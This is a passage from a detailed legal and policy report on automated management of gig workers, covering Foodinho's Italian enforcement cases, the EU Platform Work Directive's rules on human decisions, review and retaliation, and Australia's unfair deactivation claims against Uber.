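Foodinho said that an employee had disabled the account by hand as soon as the company learned of the accident, so that nobody else could use it. The employee had to select a reason from a list that did not include death, so the recorded reason was "other". The system then sent its message automatically. Foodinho told the Garante in December 2022 that the message had been sent in error, and in March 2023 it attributed this to human error.

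If the company's version is correct, a person decided to close the account, and a law requiring a human decision would have made no difference. Only the message was automated, and nobody checked it before it went out.

The inspection also found that in 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy and recorded 53,861 as blocked. Only 36,545 couriers made a delivery that year, so the count of blocked accounts must include repeat blocks or inactive accounts.

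Foodinho could block an account because a document had expired, for example, or because the rider had collected too much cash from customers without paying it in. The first message was automatic, and a person became involved only when the rider sent something in to get the account reopened. Before deactivating an account, Foodinho gave the rider six days to answer an accusation such as fraud, and its operations team read any reply. That is more warning than Manjang got. But Foodinho suspended the account during those six days, so the rider lost income before anyone had considered his answer.

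### The Garante's two orders

The Garante had already fined Foodinho €2.6 million on 10 June 2021, in its first decision about riders. It found that the company had not properly explained how its algorithm evaluated them and had given them no way to challenge its decisions, according to Zona-M's *Foodinho and Glovo get a slap on the wrist* (2021). Foodinho had to change how it handled riders' data and check that its algorithms for booking slots and assigning orders, including the ranking, did not discriminate, as Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021) explains.

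On 13 November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho again, for €5 million, for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It also banned the company from further use of the riders' facial recognition data, QuotidianoPiù (2024) reported. The provisions listed in Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* include Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which sets out safeguards for automated decisions, so riders' ability to challenge the software was still at issue three years after the first order.

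The new order required Foodinho to prevent improper and discriminatory uses of scores based on customer feedback, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). It also had to comply with Italy's rules on monitoring workers remotely. Until August 2023, the app tracked riders' locations even when it was closed, according to *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches* by Centro Diritti Umani, Università di Padova. EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* notes that Glovo supplies its app to subsidiaries in other countries. Regulators in those countries could use the Italian findings but do not have to.

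### Prosecutors step in

In February 2026 Milan's prosecutors went much further than the Garante and placed Foodinho under judicial control while investigating it for *caporalato*, the Italian crime of exploiting workers in need. Under judicial control, a court-appointed administrator works alongside the company's managers to end the illegal practices. The prosecutors argued that the app organised the riders' work by assigning them orders, tracking them and linking their pay to their performance and availability. Three quarters of the riders they sampled earned less than the poverty line, according to L'Indipendente's *Caporalato e sfruttamento la multinazionale Glovo finisce in amministrazione controllata* (2026).

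Judge Roberto Crepaldi confirmed the measure. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Gip validates commissioner of Glovo* reports that he ordered Foodinho to regularise its riders, recalculate their past pay and introduce an algorithm that guaranteed pay compatible with Italy's constitution. According to Prima Pagina News' *Deliveroo come Glovo* (2026), the prosecutors placed Deliveroo under judicial control as well on 25 February.

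Domani's *Glovo, i pm di Milano* reported that Foodinho asked the court in June to lift the judicial control. It offered at least €3 per delivery and €14 an hour, up from €2.50 and €10. The prosecutors objected that the hourly figure left out the time riders spend waiting between deliveries. Using June data on about 26,000 riders, they calculated that the formula would leave more than 28 per cent of working time unpaid, or about 13 hours a month per rider, according to Il Post's *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario* (2026). They said that more than half the riders would earn less than €14 an hour even by the company's method of counting. Foodinho said nearly all of them would earn at least that much.

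The dispute over waiting time also matters for refusals, because a rider who declines an order goes back to waiting. If the platform doesn't pay for waiting, she loses money even if her rank stays the same.

Unions have also taken Foodinho to court over safety. In a case decided on 10 December 2025, a union alleged that the company had ignored its request to see the risk assessment for riders' work (Tribunale di Milano, 2025). A Turin court has ordered Glovo to take specific health and safety measures, according to USB's statement *Rider, cos'altro ci serve*.

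The Milan prosecutors also wanted Foodinho to hire all its riders as employees, but a judge refused on 21 September 2026. NT+ Lavoro's *Spazio alla contrattazione per tutelare le condizioni di lavoro* (2026) explains that prosecutors could act to secure minimum pay but not to determine the form of the contract. Employment status was a matter for the labour courts, according to Zazoom's *Rider Glovo il gip respinge l’istanza del pm* (2026). The prosecutors had appealed by 23 September, according to Zazoom's *La procura di Milano fa appello al Riesame contro l’ordinanza del gip* (2026). Unions and employers were meanwhile preparing for talks on the law that would implement the EU Platform Work Directive in Italy.

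## The EU Platform Work Directive

The Uber drivers in Amsterdam relied on data protection law and the unions in Bologna on discrimination law, because the EU had no law specifically about managing people with software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is the first such law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose it, which means writing its minimum rules into their own law.

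The European Commission proposed the directive in December 2021, and much of the negotiation that followed was about who should count as an employee. Governments adopted it on 14 October 2024 with no votes against and only Germany abstaining, according to *Zero for 27* (2026), a Thoughts of European blog post about the directive's slow transposition into national law.

### Who the directive covers

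Under the directive, a business is a digital labour platform if it provides a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor those people or make decisions about them. Delivery apps qualify, as do websites that pay people at home to label images. The company can have its headquarters anywhere, as long as the work takes place in the EU. The definition excludes rental sites, resale marketplaces and websites that only advertise cleaners. It also generally excludes warehouses that use similar software on their own staff.

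Everyone who works through a platform, including the self-employed, has the directive's rights on personal data, explanations and human decisions. Only people who are employees, or should be classified as employees, have its rights on safety and on consultation through representatives.

Many couriers and drivers have a contract with a fleet company or another subcontractor instead of the platform. Article 3 requires countries to give them the same level of protection as people with a direct contract. In *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), Wray (2026) argues that when a subcontractor's courier wants a review of a decision by the platform's software, the two companies must cooperate so that she can get one as easily as a courier who contracts with the platform.

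People who work on a rented account are worse off. The Commission set up an expert group to help governments transpose the directive into national law, and Wray says the group's report treats undeclared platform work as outside the directive. Many of the people working on rented accounts are undocumented migrants, who already risk deportation if they complain.

### The presumption of employment

Under Article 5, a court or labour authority must presume that someone is an employee if it finds facts that indicate "direction and control" by the platform. The platform then has to prove that the person isn't an employee. National law still defines what an employee is.

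A courier might show a labour inspector screenshots of a compulsory route, a deadline and a warning about late deliveries. According to Wray, the Commission's expert group considers it sufficient if the facts make subordination "plausible or at least possible". This is a lower standard of proof than in an ordinary employment case.

The Commission's 2021 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)762* (2024), set out a common European test that presumed employment if a platform met two of five signs of control. One sign was restricting people's freedom to accept or refuse tasks, including through sanctions. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to require three signs out of seven, while the European Parliament wanted to presume employment for everyone, according to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *Implementing the presumption of employment of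 the platform work directive* (2025). They could not agree on a list, so the final directive has none, and each country decides how to set up the presumption.

A penalty for refusing work can help prove that a platform controls its workers. The European Parliament and Council recognise in the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, that a platform can exert control through "punitive measures or other forms of adverse treatment or pressure". A driver whose rank falls when he declines rides can use this against the argument, accepted by the Amsterdam appeal judges, that being free to decline them is a sign of self-employment.

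European courts have classified platform workers as employees more often than not. Wray cites a count of European rulings up to February 2024 by the labour law scholar Christina Hießl. It includes 508 rulings that classified platform workers as employees, 143 that classified them as self-employed, and 49 that put them in some other category. The count covers only cases brought to court, so it doesn't show what share of all platform workers are employees.

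Employers often cite *Yodel*, a 2020 order by the Court of Justice about a British parcel courier. It lists four freedoms that point to self-employment: using substitutes, choosing tasks, working for competitors and setting one's own hours. Wray describes a proposal by Polish employers that would have let any one of these freedoms block the presumption of employment. But the Court looked for all four together and also required the independence to be real.

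The presumption of employment applies only from 2 December 2026, even for people already working for a platform, and countries don't have to use it in tax, criminal or social security cases. A platform can also rebut it. Barry Reynolds, an Irish employment lawyer quoted in Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive*, expects that to happen in many cases in Ireland, where someone who does not have to do the work personally cannot be an employee.

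### What platforms must disclose in advance

Article 7 bans platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotions or private conversations, infer traits such as health or union membership, predict whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union, or collect data about them while they are off work. Platforms may compare a courier's selfie with an earlier photo of the same courier, as Uber did with Manjang, but may not identify a courier by searching a database of other people's faces.

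Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers in writing, and in plain language:

- which automated systems they use and what those systems monitor
- what kinds of decision the systems make or support
- the main parameters, their relative importance, and how a worker's data or behaviour affects the result
- the grounds for restricting, suspending or closing an account, or for refusing to pay for work

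Workers must get a concise version by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask for it. They can also request a detailed version.

Under Article 9, Deliveroo would have had to tell its Italian riders which factors mattered most in their ranking, and Foodinho would have to disclose something like the four weights that Italian inspectors obtained. The duty also applies when software only supports a human decision. Potocka-Sionek (2024), in *Gestión de algoritmos. El caso del trabajo en plataformas*, points out that this fills a gap in the GDPR, under which a company can avoid explaining a system by denying that its decisions are fully automated.

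Platforms will probably resist giving details. Wray notes that companies often use the GDPR's protection of trade secrets to refuse requests for data, and expects the same wording to apply here. "Relative importance" is also vague. A platform might rank its factors without giving percentages, so a courier would know that declining orders matters but not how many she can decline before she loses shifts.

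### When a person has to decide

Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to oversee how automated decisions affect individuals, and to evaluate these effects with workers' representatives at least every two years. The directive does not require a person to approve every offer or route. According to Wray, the Commission's expert group thinks platforms could comply with Article 10 by checking a representative sample.

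Article 10(2) requires that the people who carry out this oversight have the competence, training and authority to do it, including the authority to override the software. The platform may not dismiss them, discipline them or treat them badly for doing their job. Without this protection, an employee who keeps rejecting the fraud software's recommendations might fear retaliation, because doing so takes up the company's time and perhaps costs it money.

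Article 10(5) sets a much stricter rule for serious decisions. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision of "equivalent detriment", "shall be taken by a human being". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 10(5) has no exceptions for contracts or consent. It also has none for short suspensions, so the automated temporary suspensions for which the Dutch regulator fined Uber would be unlawful under it.

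The directive also makes no exception for emergencies. If a platform suspects at 3 a.m. that a thief is using a courier's account, a person has to be on duty to block it. Keeping someone on duty is costly, especially for a small platform, though that person can also phone the courier.

Article 10(5) might even cover some ranking systems. Under the directive's recitals, restricting an account means any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including on access to work assignments. Deliveroo's system in Italy did roughly that when it made riders with low scores wait until 5 p.m. to book shifts. If a court applied the definition literally, a human would have to decide every Monday which riders went into the 5 p.m. group. Courts may hesitate to go that far, since recitals guide the interpretation of a directive but don't create duties.

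Article 10(5) is weak because it doesn't specify how much thought a person must give to the decision to close an account. Article 10(2) requires competence and authority of the staff who oversee the system, but the directive doesn't expressly extend those requirements to whoever closes an account. A platform could give one employee 240 fraud flags in an eight-hour shift, which allows two minutes for each, and claim that a human being had taken every decision.

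A worker could respond by citing the Amsterdam appeal ruling, which found the role of Uber's reviewers purely symbolic, and *SCHUFA*, which held that a score can itself be the decision if people rely heavily on it. But both rulings interpret the GDPR, so a court would have to apply their reasoning to the directive. EU countries could avoid the dispute by requiring the decision-maker to read the worker's side before deciding. The directive allows them to require this but does not oblige them to.

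### One suspension, date by date

Article 11 covers what happens after a decision. Suppose a country has copied the article's deadlines word for word into its law, and a self-employed courier is working there on Monday 1 February 2027.

- **Monday 1 February.** Software flags three of her deliveries as possible fraud. An employee decides to suspend her, with immediate effect. The platform must give her written reasons that same day.
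- **Tuesday 2 February.** She calls the contact person whom the platform has to designate. This person must have the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and the reasons with her.
- **Friday 5 February.** She requests a review. A union may be able to do this for her, depending on national law.
- **Friday 19 February.** This is the last day for the platform to send her a precise and substantiated written reply.

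The process under Article 11 is much better than the one Manjang went through. It also closes a loophole in the GDPR by covering decisions that software merely supported, so a platform can't avoid a review by showing that an employee made the final decision.

But the courier has no right to be heard before the suspension, since the platform can give its reasons on the day the suspension takes effect. The directive also does not require the platform to reopen her account while it considers her case. If she normally earns €400 a week, she will have lost more than €1,000 by 19 February.

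Article 11, headed "Human review", doesn't require a new person to look at the case, so the employee who suspended a worker could also review the suspension. The contact person needs authority to discuss the decision, but not necessarily to change it.

### When the platform has to correct its decision

If the suspension infringed the courier's rights, Article 11(3) requires the platform to put it right "without delay", and no later than two weeks after "the adoption of the decision". It is unclear which decision this means.

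Article 11(3) refers to the decision that infringed the worker's rights, which most literally means the suspension. The platform adopted that decision on 1 February, so on this reading it would have to restore her account by 15 February, four days before its reply to her is due. Wray reads the article this way. The *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, repeats the wording without explaining which decision it means.

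The two weeks could instead be counted from the platform's decision on the review. The platform would then investigate first and correct its mistakes afterwards, which is a sensible order. The directive's history gives this reading some support. The Commission's proposal required a reply within one week and rectification "without delay", with no fixed limit, as EU Monitor shows. Lawmakers later added the two-week limit for rectification, but the matching recital still mentions a fixed limit only for the reply. They may not have noticed that the two deadlines conflict.

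The table shows the dates on each reading if the platform replies on the last possible day.

| Courier requests a review | Reply due | Correction due, counting from the suspension | Correction due, counting from the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | 19 February | 15 February | 5 March |
| 22 February | 8 March | 15 February | 22 March |

The second row is the bigger problem for the literal reading. If the courier spends three weeks getting advice from her union, the deadline for correcting the decision passes before she complains. This reading still makes some sense, because a platform should correct an unlawful suspension whether or not the worker asks. But a platform might argue that after 15 February it owes her only compensation, which the article provides for where rectification "is not possible".

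The literal reading fits the wording better, and it is also better for the courier, provided the missed deadline doesn't let the platform keep her suspended. On either reading, "without delay" means a platform that discovers its mistake on 10 February can't wait for the deadline. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU, but national parliaments could prevent most disputes by requiring platforms to restore the account by 15 February or, if the worker asks later, on the day of the reply.

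A platform also has no duty to rectify a decision unless the decision infringes the worker's rights. The recitals give labour rights, non-discrimination and data protection as examples. Suppose the courier made the three deliveries honestly, but her contract lets the platform suspend anyone on reasonable suspicion. The suspension was a mistake, but it may not have infringed any of her rights. She could argue that the fraud record breaches the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. If she were an employee, she could usually rely on dismissal law as well, which Article 11 leaves in place.

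### Evidence and redress

If the courier can't resolve the dispute with the platform, Article 18 gives her access to "timely, effective and impartial" dispute resolution, and to compensation for infringements of her rights under the directive. She keeps these rights after her contract ends. Countries can choose whether courts or other bodies handle these disputes, and the directive doesn't define "timely".

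Article 21 requires that courts be able to order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material, with measures to protect it. Under Article 19, unions and other organisations with a legitimate interest can bring or support cases for one or more workers. Wray explains that this is important because in many countries unions can represent workers only in labour courts, while disputes about data are heard elsewhere.

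Article 20 requires platforms to give workers a private channel to communicate with each other and with their representatives, and forbids platforms from monitoring it. A courier who receives fewer offers can't tell from her own records whether the platform is penalising her. If forty couriers compare their records, they may see that offers fell only for those who had declined orders.

Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of the rules on data, information and human decisions. They can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit.

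### Retaliation, and the courier who says no

Two articles of the directive protect workers from retaliation. Article 22 requires member states to protect them from any adverse treatment resulting from a complaint to the platform or from legal proceedings to enforce their rights. Article 23 bans platforms from dismissing workers, or doing anything equivalent, because they exercised their rights under the directive. According to the recitals, suspending an account is equivalent to dismissal.

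Article 23 also shifts the burden of proof. If a platform closes a courier's account two days after she requested a review of her pay, she can ask for the grounds in writing. If she shows facts that suggest retaliation, the platform has to prove that it had another reason. (Countries can make exceptions for proceedings in which the court itself investigates the facts.)

This shift in the burden of proof does not apply to milder penalties. Article 22 protects a courier who gets fewer offers after she complains, but the directive doesn't require the platform to prove why her offers fell. Wray reports that the Commission's expert group would treat "shadow-banning", or quietly withholding work, as a possible preparation for dismissal, which Article 23 also forbids. That reading helps the courier only if the platform was preparing to dismiss her.

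Declining a task is harder to fit into either article. A courier might turn down an order because the street is flooded and then fall in rank. She hasn't complained to the platform, and the directive contains no right to decline work. If she also reports the flood, her report may count as a complaint, but the platform can still claim that it lowered her rank for declining the order and would have done so without the report.

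The directive still gives some help to a worker who receives fewer offers after declining orders. The platform should have told her in advance if declining orders affects her rank. She can request an explanation for the drop in offers, because the recitals say this right covers "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions". She can also use the penalty as evidence that she is an employee. The directive therefore helps her discover a penalty for refusing work, but it does not clearly forbid such penalties. Italy goes further and already bans giving riders less work because they did not accept a job. Article 26 lets countries keep or introduce rules that are more favourable to workers.

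### Safety rules for employees only

Article 12 comes closest to protecting the courier in the flooded street. It requires platforms to assess the risks their automated systems pose to workers' safety and health, including accidents and stress, and to take preventive measures. It also bans them from using these systems in a way that "puts undue pressure" on workers or endangers them. An employee could argue that a platform violates this ban if its ranking system penalizes her for declining dangerous orders.

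A self-employed courier cannot rely on Article 12, even though the road and the deadline pose the same danger to them as to an employed courier using the same app. According to the recitals, this is because EU law reserves rights on health and safety at work for workers in the legal sense. Wray wants countries to extend the safety rules to everyone who works through a platform. He reads Article 12 as already giving the self-employed access to channels for reporting danger and harassment, but its wording mentions only employees, and the recitals only encourage countries to include others.

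The presumption of employment can help here, because a courier who wins employee status is also covered by the safety rules. But she is unlikely to win that status before she has to decide whether to ride through the water.

### The exception for business users

Article 11 doesn't apply to "business users" as defined in Regulation 2019/1150, an EU law on fairness for businesses that sell through online platforms. These are people or companies that use an online intermediary to offer goods or services to consumers. A self-employed cleaner who finds private households through an app might be one, but a freelance translator who works only for companies would not be, because companies aren't consumers.

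Business users still get reasons for a suspension, and some protections that Article 11 lacks. Regulation 2019/1150 normally requires a platform to give them 30 days' notice before ending its service to them entirely, with exceptions for cases such as repeated breaches of its terms. Except on small platforms, they can also use an internal complaints system. But they lose the right to a contact person and to a reply within two weeks. Business users are excluded only from Article 11, so a human must still make any decision to suspend them.

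It is unclear how many drivers and couriers are business users. In cases that Wray discusses in connection with employment status, the Court of Justice has treated Uber as a transport company, not a mere digital intermediary. A driver could cite those cases to argue that he doesn't sell rides through an intermediary, and that Article 11 therefore protects him. Platforms that only connect customers with independent traders have a stronger claim to the exception.

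The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would repeal Regulation 2019/1150 but temporarily keep some provisions that other laws refer to. If the EU adopts the repeal and does not amend Article 11 before those provisions expire, the directive would exclude people from its review procedure because of a law that no longer protects them.

### Four countries on time

Haász (2026), citing the news site EUobserver, reports in the Hungarian outlet 444 that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Estonia, Italy and Slovakia, but not Lithuania. All four must give workers at least the rights in the directive, including a human decision on every suspension. The Commission still has to check whether their laws do so.

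According to Haász, Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the directive's requirements. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. Spain introduced its own presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium did so in 2023, although Spain's covers only delivery work, as Parekh and Bell note.

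Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. France was still drafting its law, and its labour minister had said it would be late.

Some of the obstacles are legal. Parekh and Bell, of Littler, a law firm that advises employers, describe a problem in Germany with the duty to consult workers' representatives. German employers normally consult an elected works council, but in January 2026 the Federal Labour Court ruled that a delivery area run purely through an app is not an "establishment" that can have its own council. The new law will have to provide another way to consult representatives. Ireland currently has no presumption of employment, and many of its employers do not recognise unions, so it has more to create from scratch.

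Germany abstained from the 2024 vote on the directive because its governing coalition was divided. Witzak (2026) argues in *A window of opportunity at risk* that the debate on transposition has narrowed to who counts as an employee, neglecting issues such as explanations and safeguards against opaque deactivation. A country that argues for two years about the presumption of employment also delays the rule on human decisions, which depends much less on national definitions of employment.

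Governments face little immediate pressure to transpose the directive quickly. The Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which can fine them, but such cases take years. Interia's opinion piece *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026) warns that Poland now risks severe penalties. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for transposing a directive on whistle-blowers late, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, a small sum for a country of its size. On deadline day, Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu urged governments to transpose the platform work directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported.

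### What unions and employers want from the national laws

Unions want countries to go beyond the minimum. In the ETUC's guide, Wray proposes a presumption that labour inspectors can apply without going to court and that stays in force while a platform challenges it. He also wants fines linked to a platform's turnover. In Greece, fourteen delivery workers' unions called for stronger protections in a memorandum to the labour ministry's legislative committee on 5 October (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections*).

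Unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Under Article 26, the directive is not a valid ground for reducing platform workers' existing protection, but a government could still reduce it and give a different reason.

The ETUC accuses platforms of lobbying to dilute and delay the national laws. Employers' lawyers emphasise the uncertainty. Parekh and Bell warn of "a slew of misclassification claims" and call the consultation duties onerous. The concern about uncertainty is reasonable, since a platform that operates in 27 countries may face 27 versions of the presumption of employment, largely because negotiators could not agree on a common European test.

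### What a worker in a late country can use

If software suspends a Berlin courier's account in December 2026, the courier can't sue the platform on the basis of Article 10(5) alone, because the Court of Justice has held since the 1980s that a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, people can rely on its sufficiently clear and unconditional provisions against the state, but not against platforms, which are private businesses.

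She can still use the GDPR, which applies directly throughout the EU, and any protection German law already gives her. She can also ask the judge to interpret German law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. This could help where a statute uses a broad term such as "good faith", because a judge might decide that a suspension without reasons or human involvement does not meet that standard. It won't help where German law clearly conflicts with the directive.

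Her last option is to sue the German state. Under the Court's *Francovich* ruling of 1991, a government that fails to transpose a directive can owe compensation to people who lose out as a result. Missing the deadline without adopting any measures is a serious enough breach to meet the test for liability. The courier would also have to prove that the missing law caused her loss, which is difficult when the law concerns who takes a decision. The government could reply that an employee at the platform would have looked at the same fraud flag and suspended her anyway.

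## Australia's unfair deactivation claims

Self-employed couriers and drivers in Australia can ask the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, to restore an account that a platform has closed and to award the pay they lost in the meantime. They don't have to prove that they are employees. Parliament created this claim in 2024 by adding Part 3A-3 to the Fair Work Act, and workers have been able to bring it since 26 February 2025.

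### Who can claim

The claim is open to "employee-like" workers, meaning independent contractors in a weak position. The Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) quotes the definition. A contractor on a platform qualifies if she does all or most of the work herself and meets at least two of these conditions:

- she has low bargaining power
- she earns no more than an employee doing comparable work
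- she has little authority over how she works

Regulations can add further conditions. Uber accepted that Hotak, the driver in that case, was employee-like, so the parties did not argue about worker status, an issue the Dutch courts have been considering for years.

The worker must also have used the platform regularly for at least six months. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement, Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024) explains that an average of 60 hours of paid work a month, or paid work on three days a week, is regular enough, and that a few weeks off don't disqualify the worker. Waiting for orders doesn't count as paid work. A courier who is online for 25 hours a week but spends 12 of them delivering averages about 52 paid hours a month, so she would need to meet the three-day test.

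Two Uber Eats couriers lost their claims because of gaps in their work. Priyansh Singh Panwar had stopped working for nine weeks, which interrupted the required six months of regular work, according to HR Legal (2025). HRD Australia's *Fair Work rejects Uber Eats driver's unfair deactivation claim* reports that a courier named Dugan had worked regularly in two separate periods, but the Commission refused to add them together.

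Contractors who earn more than a threshold that changes each year can't claim either, according to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Building Cooperative Workplaces reforms* (2026).

Workers have 21 days from the deactivation to apply, and the Commission extends this only in exceptional circumstances. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026), one of a series of online case summaries, describes an Uber Eats courier who applied 64 days late. He cited a death in the family, his mental health, financial hardship and his attempts to resolve the matter with Uber, but the Commission rejected his claim. Workers who appeal through a platform's own process should therefore apply to the Commission as well.

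The Act also covers suspensions, and restrictions so severe that the worker effectively can no longer work. It doesn't cover milder penalties. The Federal Register of Legislation gives the example of a worker who gets lower preference for some jobs because of poor ratings. Under this definition, a Deliveroo rider in Italy whose ranking left her with an hour or two of work a week might have had a claim, but a rider who lost half her shifts probably would not.

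### The Deactivation Code

The minister for workplace relations made a Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, which sets out what a platform must do before it removes someone for their conduct or capacity to do the work. A platform that followed the Code has a complete defence. The original version, from December 2024, has five main steps:

1. The platform warns the worker in writing that she risks deactivation. It gives the reason and tells her where she can get help, including from a union.
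2. If it has reasonable grounds to consider deactivation justified, it sends her a preliminary notice with its reasons and a reasonable period to respond.
3. She can respond in writing or orally and ask to speak to a representative of the platform. She may bring someone to support her, but not a lawyer acting professionally.
4. A human representative considers her response, and the platform makes any further inquiries that are reasonably warranted.
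5. The platform decides. It may end her access only for a valid reason that it considers, on reasonable grounds, to be established. It must send a final notice as soon as reasonably practicable.

The worker therefore gets to answer before the platform makes its final decision, which the EU directive doesn't guarantee. But the platform may suspend her while it decides, and it can skip the warning if the matter is serious enough for an immediate suspension. The Code sets no fixed deadlines and requires only reasonable efforts to finish within a reasonable time, whereas the directive gives platforms two weeks to answer a request for review.

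None of these steps applies to a deactivation for serious misconduct, because such a deactivation is never unfair under the Act. A platform can't rely on this exception just by alleging misconduct, since the Fair Work Commission decides whether it occurred. In October 2025, Uber tried to use the exception against a driver named Mansoor, but the Commission ordered it to reactivate him and pay his lost earnings. Uber also failed to establish serious misconduct in *Anwar Kareem Al Hussein v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), which concerned a complaint of sexually inappropriate behaviour.

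Under another exception, a platform may suspend a worker for up to seven business days if it reasonably believes that the suspension is necessary for someone's safety, that the worker has been dishonest or that they lack a required licence. It may also do so to investigate one of these matters.

The Code lists reasons that may justify deactivation, such as violence, fraud, speeding and failing to meet the platform's standards. The Federal Register of Legislation gives a minimum rating and a minimum work completion rate as examples of such standards. A courier who abandons deliveries because the roads are flooded could fall below a minimum completion rate. The Code accepts only reasonable requirements, so she could argue that the standard was unreasonable in a flood. However, the Code gives her no express right to stop. New South Wales has dealt with dangerous digital work systems separately,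 through its safety law.

### Uber restores an account before the hearing

If a deactivation was unfair, the Commission can order the platform to restore the worker to the position she would have been in without it. With that order, it can also award lost pay, taking into account what she earned elsewhere. It can't award any other compensation, such as for distress, so a worker who doesn't want to return to the platform gets nothing.

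Lost pay depends on a reactivation order, so Uber could try to avoid paying it by restoring an account before the hearing and arguing that there was nothing left to order.

Mohammad Shareef Hotak's case tested that argument. At about 11 p.m. on 24 March 2025, he picked up three passengers in Adelaide. One told Uber that Hotak had threatened them with a baseball bat. Hotak said he had told them to stop using drugs in his car and get out, and that they had then attacked him from behind. He called the emergency number and went to the police. Uber sent him a preliminary notice on 29 March and ended his access on 8 April.

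Uber restored Hotak's account on 19 May, just before its response to his claim was due. It conceded that it couldn't show the deactivation had been fair but argued that a remedy was no longer available. Hotak's union replied that, on this argument, a platform could wait until after a hearing, restore the account and leave the worker with no remedy for months without income. The union added that the exception for suspensions of up to seven business days would be pointless if workers lost their claims as soon as they got their accounts back.

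On 23 September 2025 a Full Bench, the Commission's appeal panel, ordered reactivation anyway and told the parties to work out his lost pay. Motro and Setter (2025), in *Uber driver to be paid “lost pay” following unfair deactivation*, treat the ruling as clarifying the remedies available against platforms. Uber can still limit what it owes by restoring an account early, but this doesn't cancel what the driver has already lost. The issue arose again in March 2026 in the Fair Work Commission's *Tanzeel Ur Rehman v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), which lists "tactical reinstatement" among its subjects. Uber Eats did not contest the fairness of that deactivation either.

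Hotak's union also pointed out that an unfair deactivation interrupts a driver's work, so after he returns he might need another six months before the Act protects him again. In a later case, a Deputy President addressed this by ordering Uber to restore a driver's access and deeming him to have worked regularly since he lost it.

### Umair Ayyub and the 85 per cent rule

Umair Ayyub had worked for Uber since September 2018. He completed more than 18,000 passenger trips and then moved to Uber Eats in Canberra, where he made more than 5,856 deliveries without a recorded complaint about a defective order. On 8 July 2025, Uber closed his account because his satisfaction rating was too low.

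Customers and restaurants rated the Uber Eats driver with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Uber introduced a minimum of 85 per cent thumbs-up in late 2024 but didn't tell him until 21 February 2025. Only 7.2 per cent of deliveries got any rating, according to HRD Australia's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*. Of his last 100 ratings before the preliminary notice, 20 were negative, and nine of those came without an explanation. One restaurant complained that he had no delivery bag, although he gave unchallenged evidence that he always used one.

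Uber also never told couriers how it calculated the score. It kept a running score from the day it first notified a courier about the threshold, and separately required 85 per cent over the last ten rated trips. Ayyub reached 85.7 per cent after his final warning, but his earlier ratings kept his running score too low.

The following illustration shows how much luck can affect such a test. Assume that a courier pleases 88 per cent of the people who rate him, and that each rating is independent of the others. Over 100 ratings, he has about a 14 per cent chance of scoring below 85 per cent. Over ten ratings he needs at least nine thumbs-up, because eight would be only 80 per cent. His chance of getting nine or ten is

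10 × 0.88⁹ × 0.12 + 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

so he has about a 34 per cent chance of missing the target, even though he is better than the standard requires. A courier who pleases only 80 per cent of raters would pass the same test about 38 per cent of the time.

These aren't the odds of losing an account, because Uber also used the running score and sent warnings first. Real ratings also aren't fully independent. A courier who delivers mostly to apartment blocks with nowhere to park may get several bad ratings for the same reason. Using more ratings would reduce the effect of luck. But if customers rate 7.2 per cent of deliveries, a courier needs about 1,400 deliveries to collect 100 ratings, and some of those ratings may be very old by then.

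In his response to Uber, Ayyub described Canberra's parking, its traffic and the difficulty of delivering to apartments. A review team in the Philippines or India assessed the response, but Uber allowed the team to consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include his explanations. Software had issued the warnings and the preliminary notice, and the Full Bench found that before the review stage "no human is involved in any decision-making".

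On 10 April 2026 the Full Bench ruled that the deactivation was unfair. It held that the Code calls for a judgment about the circumstances, which "would need to be made by a human actor". The platform therefore needs a person to make that judgment before it sends the preliminary notice, as well as someone to consider the reply.

This is clearer than the EU directive's rule on human decisions. Ayyub's reviewers may have read everything he wrote, but Uber's instructions prevented them from acting on most of it. Their review could therefore be as symbolic as the one in Kraków, and a platform can't fix that by hiring more reviewers.

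The Full Bench also found that:

- the threshold was unreasonable as Uber applied it, because Uber judged couriers partly on ratings from before it told them about the standard
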